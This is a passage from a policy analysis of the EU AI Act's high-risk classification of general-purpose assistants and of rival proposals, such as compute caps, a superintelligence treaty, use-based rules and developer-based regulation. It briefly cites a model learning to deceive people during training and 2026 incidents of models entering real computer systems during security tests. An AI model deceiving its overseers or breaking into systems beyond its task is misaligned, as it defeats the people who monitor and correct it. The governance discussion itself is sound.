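BSA puts the legal objection more strongly in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (September 2026). It argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. If such a system is high-risk whenever those uses are foreseeable, its classification depends on what it can do, but the Act refers to what its provider intends. BSA therefore wants the Commission to remove the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

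Removing that sentence would probably not change the result for any of the three versions. A different sentence contains the main rule, that broad presentation without consistent limits brings in high-risk uses. The silent version would still fail because of its materials, regardless of what the assistant can do.

Abel Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of about 180 members that advises the Commission. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas rejects the industry's reading and argues that paragraph 12 makes a system high-risk only if the provider sells it for everything without genuinely excluding high-risk uses, not merely because the system is capable. Providers can meet the high-risk requirements for the relevant parts of a product, meet them for the whole product, or avoid them by building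 a version that blocks those uses.

Dantas argues that companies can restrict their models, and points out that ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make bombs. This shows that developers can train models to refuse some requests, but requests about hiring are harder to recognise than requests about bombs. An employer could ask which of ten people would be best at running a night shift without mentioning that they are job applicants. A strict filter might also stop a job seeker from getting help with a CV.

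Both BSA and Dantas discuss technical barriers, but the last sentence of paragraph 12 requires limits that the provider describes clearly in all its materials. A provider could apparently meet this requirement without making the banned use impossible. The draft does not specify whether a clear ban still counts once the provider knows that many customers ignore it, as they do with chatbots' medical disclaimers.

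The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raises a different objection in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It warns that paragraph 12 makes it hard to separate a system's intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. The three versions suggest one way to separate them. Ranking applicants is misuse if the seller has clearly excluded it, and part of the purpose if the seller has advertised the assistant for everything. This works less well when the seller's materials are ambiguous, so DIHK's request for sample wording and a checklist seems reasonable.

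DLA Piper takes a position between BSA's and Dantas's. It thinks the draft mostly leaves the burden with the organisation that decides to use an assistant for a high-risk purpose. But it finds that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, which a provider can avoid only by clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses. This may be difficult, since many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research or decisions in public bodies.

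Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider intends, so DLA Piper's view that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose system is less convincing. The user's choice matters mainly through Article 25, after the provider has described the product.

BSA is right that paragraph 12 would put many current assistants in the high-risk class unless their sellers changed something. But paragraph 12 would not eliminate the category of general-purpose systems, because a seller could keep an assistant broad and exclude only the listed uses. A system can also be both general-purpose and high-risk. Article 75(2) of the Act, reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*, already refers to general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose.

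A seller that excluded these uses could still lose considerable business, because it could no longer promote its assistant to recruiters for shortlisting, to schools for grading or to banks for deciding who gets a loan. ACT, by contrast, wants to rely on paragraph 12, and asks the Commission to confirm that a clearly limited product does not become high-risk because the model inside it can do more. Companies that sell narrow products built on general models have much less to lose from the rule than companies that sell the assistants themselves.

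### Assistants inside larger systems

A general assistant could also become part of a high-risk system when another company connects it to other software. Suppose the assistant only copies qualifications from CVs into a table, and a separate program uses the table to rank the applicants. Copying the data might be exempt on its own but, as DIHK explains, the draft treats connected systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person.

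This prevents a company from avoiding the rules by dividing a recruitment tool into parts. But BSA fears that it could impose high-risk duties on the developer of a harmless part because of what another company did with it. BSA's argument is stronger here than on paragraph 12, because the developer may not have advertised its software for hiring or known about the connection. If the company that assembled the tool were responsible instead, as BSA suggests, applicants would still have an accountable provider.

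### The status of the draft

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and business groups warned that the draft would put too many systems, including general-purpose ones, in the high-risk class, according to Borak (2026) in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, also warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

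The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. BSA was still asking for changes to the draft in September, and Uuk reported no final guidelines in a review of developments on 24 November. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, says the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The May text of paragraph 12 therefore seems to be the latest public version. The guidelines will not bind companies or courts, even once they are final.

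### Separate duties for the model and the system

A company that develops a model and sells an assistant built on it can have two sets of duties. The duties on documentation and copyright apply because the model is general-purpose. If the assistant is high-risk, the company must also meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Dantas supports applying both sets, because the first is based on how capable a model is and the second on what people use a system for.

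In the silent version, the seller has the duties for both the model and the high-risk system. In the consistent version, the seller has the duties for the model, and the employer probably has those for the system. The employer does not become the provider of the model, because it has not trained the model further.

The July amendment also changed who supervises these companies. Under the original Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office had powers to supervise an AI system if one provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems and extended the rule to systems where another company in the same corporate group developed the model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

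National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a provider's own model. These include:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions; and
- systems for the administration of justice.

Recruitment is not on this list, so the AI Office would supervise the seller in the silent and contradictory versions. If the seller had licensed its model from an unrelated company, a national authority would normally supervise it instead. A national authority would also supervise the employer, whether as a deployer or as a provider, because the employer is outside the seller's group. The wording of an advertisement can therefore affect both which company has to answer a complaint about the ranking and which authority investigates it.

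For systems under its control, the AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to the software and impose fines. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must reply within four months and explain any decision not to act.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The duties for systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products and their safety components apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed both dates partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

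Systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for this exemption, but the amendment moved it to the new application dates. A high-risk assistant that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for a time, even if customers used it to rank applicants. The exemption may not last long because replacing the assistant's model would probably count as a significant change, and the leading companies release new models often. If the assistant is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

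## Banning general AI or regulating uses: two opposed proposals

The EU regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Some researchers would regulate mainly one or the other. One group would cap or halt the development of highly general AI and leave specialist AI largely unrestricted. Another would regulate the uses and effects of AI and focus much less on the model.

### Aguirre's three properties

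*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist, thinks that nobody could control such a system and that it would replace people instead of helping them. The table gives his definition and examples of each property.

| Property | A system has it if it | Examples | Counterexamples |
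|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Takes complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Does many tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best (across many tasks, for a general model) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

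Some of these examples conflict with the EU's approach. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a large image generator is general-purpose, while Aguirre says image generators lack generality. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learns different games without knowing their rules in advance, is general by Aguirre's test, but the Commission treats a model that can only play games as a specialist.

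GPT-4 has only one of the three properties. GPT-6 Astra, which has helped prove new theorems and can operate ordinary computer programs, probably has all three.

Under Aguirre's plan, a developer's duties increase with the number of properties its system has. A system with one would need no permission for training, though authorities might require a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) before release. With two, the developer would have to register the training and pass independent audits. With all three, the developer would need approval before training and would have to build in a shutdown mechanism that nobody could remove.

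New regulation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, passive or narrow. A narrow system has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that the developer specifically designed and trained it for.

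Aguirre would also cap every model at 10^27 FLOP of training compute and 10^20 operations per second when running. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the first limit. Reaching the second limit would take about 100,000 H100 chips at top speed.

This plan counts compute more broadly than the EU or California does. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, so a small student of a 10^26 FLOP model would also count as more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore could not get under the cap by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

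The chips would help enforce the caps. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. The authority could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. If a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 km away, because light can make a round trip of only 3,000 km in that time. Aguirre considers this practical because so few companies design and make advanced AI chips.

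Aguirre expects specialist systems and limited general ones to provide most of the benefits of AI. Companies could also combine them. For a detailed version of this idea, Aguirre cites Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" (2019), which describes advanced AI as many bounded services. A hospital might use one model to read scans and another to check for drug interactions, while doctors decide what to do with the results.

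Aguirre acknowledges that such a combination could be highly general and capable even if none of its parts were, but would consider it acceptable under strict human control. A language model operating the same two medical tools could do the same work, but the model, rather than a person, would decide what to do next. A regulator would therefore have to examine both the individual parts and how they work together.

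### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which could take decades.

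Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. The draft uses compute instead:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** countries must ban the training.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model:** countries must ban this too.
- **Between 10^22 FLOP and these limits:** the developer needs approval and may use only techniques on an approved list.
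- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** the developer needs no approval.

These limits do not depend on how general a system is. An international technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considered safe, but the United States and China could each veto an exemption. The table applies both proposals to models from earlier sections, as if their developers were training them under the new rules. The last two models are invented.

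| Model | Training compute | Aguirre's plan | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model distilled from Stockfish | 5 × 10^21 FLOP, without the teacher | One property | No approval needed |
| AlphaProof's network | At least 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | One property | Approval and monitoring |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably one property, with extra scrutiny for biological risk | Banned without an exemption |
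| General language model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | One to three properties, depending on its abilities | Banned without an exemption |
| Weather model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | One property, but must report its compute | Banned without an exemption |

The draft treaty is therefore stricter on some specialist models than the EU's rules are. For example, the developer of a large weather model would have to ask for an exemption, though it would probably get one.

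The limit on further training would stop some companies from specialising existing models. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on ten thousand contracts takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the level that needs approval. But Cursor used roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train Composer 2, about 90 times the limit.

Generality does matter in the draft's rules on research. Countries would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers and on more efficient AI chips. They would permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided it did not advance general abilities. It can be hard to know in advance whether research will do so. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, to translate text. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer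 cut the compute needed for language models by a factor of about seven.

The restrictions on research are necessary because better methods would weaken a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume from past trends, the effect after t years is:

E = C × 3^t

C is the compute a developer uses, and E is the compute originally needed to produce the same result. After three years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that originally needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

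### Verifying the treaty

Scher and colleagues do not think monitoring built into chips is reliable enough yet. A chip's owner could, for example, refuse the software update that added it. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable government, and they would rely on inspectors until then.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24, so a company could not easily do banned training on the chips it was allowed to keep outside those facilities.

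For training that needed approval, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and agree in writing. They could examine the code and data, monitor power use, rerun samples of the work and limit the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

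Research is harder to inspect because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make some tracking feasible.

They also acknowledge that it is hard to monitor what people do with finished models. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously speed up work on superintelligence much, which made this gap tolerable. That judgement may now be the most outdated part of the plan, because AI agents have improved so much since then.

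### Regulating uses and consequences

Wang and colleagues oppose making the model the main target of regulation. They identify four differences between specialist and general-purpose AI that affect how governments should regulate them.

Specialist systems that screen tenants, borrowers or job applicants raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. A general model may also write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix software, each with different risks. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size. Wang and colleagues call general-purpose models "poor regulatory targets" because rules for them would be based on these properties, which reveal little about the harm in any particular use.

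A bank can test a loan model on past loans it did not use for training. The task is clear, the possible inputs are limited and another tester can repeat the result. None of this is true of a general model. Its score on a reasoning test may be a poor predictor of how well it will advise a tenant, especially after another company has changed its instructions.

General-purpose models can reproduce copyrighted work, generate false, damaging claims about real people, imitate voices and perhaps help someone make a weapon. These problems fall under separate areas of law, each with its own experts, and a single AI law could easily oversimplify them.

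**Responsibility.** The developer of a specialist system usually knows what the customer will use it for. A general model may pass through several companies before it harms anyone. Liability often depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes people plan by phone. Once another company has fine-tuned the model, it may also be hard to tell whose work caused the harm.

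Fine-tuning does not remove these difficulties, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues still call a general model general-purpose after a company adapts it to one task. In some experiments, narrow training changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects, which supports their caution. But the label would matter less under the rules they recommend, because a lender, for example, would have to treat applicants fairly whichever kind of model it used.

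They first recommend regulating applications and consequences instead of technical design. Their example is European law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, although the resulting crops may be just as risky. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if developers switched to methods that need less training.

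They also recommend that regulators use technical measures such as compute only as a last resort, and that they look beyond AI to the whole chain of events leading to a harm. To make a biological weapon, for example, a person needs an idea, a design, materials, a laboratory and a way to release the result. Regulators should find out which steps already hold people back, which ones existing laws rely on, and whether AI makes those steps easier. If AI provides the knowledge but not the materials, stricter control of materials may do more good than a limit on models.

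### Can a narrow interface hide a general model?

A company might try to avoid a ban on general AI by giving a general model a narrow interface. The contract-review tool already has one, though for commercial reasons. A narrow interface would not exempt a new model from the draft treaty's limits, because they apply to training rather than to the finished product.

The tool could stay on sale if it used an older model. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because governments can't recall those already released for download. The group estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

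A company applying for an exemption might give a new general model a narrow interface and describe it as medical technology. A model trained on text from across the internet would still be general even if only doctors could use it, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing because they could see the training data.

However, some narrow jobs need broad knowledge. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, although driving sounds like one task. An exemption for driving could therefore let a company build a fairly general model.

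Aguirre's protection for narrow systems would probably not cover the contract tool, because its model was not designed and trained only for contracts. The seller could argue instead that the tool was passive or reliably under control. A fixed list of permitted outputs would support this argument much better than a system prompt. If the public could download the model, Aguirre would want regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

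Companies may find it hard to stay within the rules even if they aren't trying to disguise their systems. Aguirre acknowledges that improving one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, so a very general and capable model may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training such models to be poor at planning.

He also expects that companies under a compute cap might spend half their allowance on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system could be better than any human in its own field and nearly as good as people at most other things, which would make it hard to call a specialist.

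Both proposals may also miss specialist models that are dangerous in themselves. Aguirre would put an expert virology model in a stricter class even if it were narrow and passive, but the draft treaty would not restrict such a model if it were small.

### Can use-based rules reach harm before release?

Some harm can happen before a product has any declared use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a foreign government stealing a powerful training method, an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems, and a model learning to deceive people during training. Customers could do little about any of these, and might not detect the deception. The 2026 incidents in which models entered real computer systems during security tests also happened outside any product's intended use.

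Rules about uses can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and to services such as loans. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

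Wang and colleagues' proposal covers the consequences of AI as well as its applications, so a company could be liable for harm from a use it never advertised. This is an advantage over rules that depend on a seller's stated purpose, but liability usually comes after the damage.

For harm that nobody could undo, they would allow technical rules, including rules that apply before training. Regulators would have to meet three conditions:

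- Rules about uses and consequences cannot deal with the risk in practice.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the technical rule are greater than its costs.

The draft treaty could meet the first condition, since nobody could pay compensation after human extinction. Scher and colleagues add that governments need to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another.

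Whether the treaty meets the other two depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the concern is common among researchers, but their opinions are weak evidence for any particular probability.

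The treaty's drawbacks are clearer. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, burdening industry and creating powers that governments could abuse. But they think the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the treaty does, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could apply the same three conditions and reject the treaty.

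### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of particular models or uses. They compare these companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous when something goes wrong elsewhere in the business. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become riskier after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve each one separately.

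They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The rules could then apply to the developer's security, staff checks and internal use of AI, as well as its models. The rules could also cover several models working together, even if each was trained with little compute.

Basing the rules on spending would avoid many disputes over how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the later stages of training once took about 1% of a model's compute, but an estimated 10% to 20% by 2025. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Spending is easier for lawmakers to follow, though a company might still argue about which costs to include.

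The proposal still draws a line between general and specialist AI. It counts only spending on models meant to "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a company could spend $2 billion on weather forecasting and stay outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect only five to ten American companies to be at the frontier, so there would be few borderline cases. They leave specialist systems to other laws.

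The main weakness of a spending limit is that a small company can build something dangerous. The developer of a hazardous biological model, or a start-up that distilled a leading chatbot, might spend far less than $1 billion. California's law has a similar gap, since its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A lower spending limit would cover more of these companies, but it would also burden more harmless ones.

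An article on the legal website Lawfare describes a related idea that the US executive branch was considering. All developers of frontier AI would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body under government supervision. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would stifle development. Officials would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.
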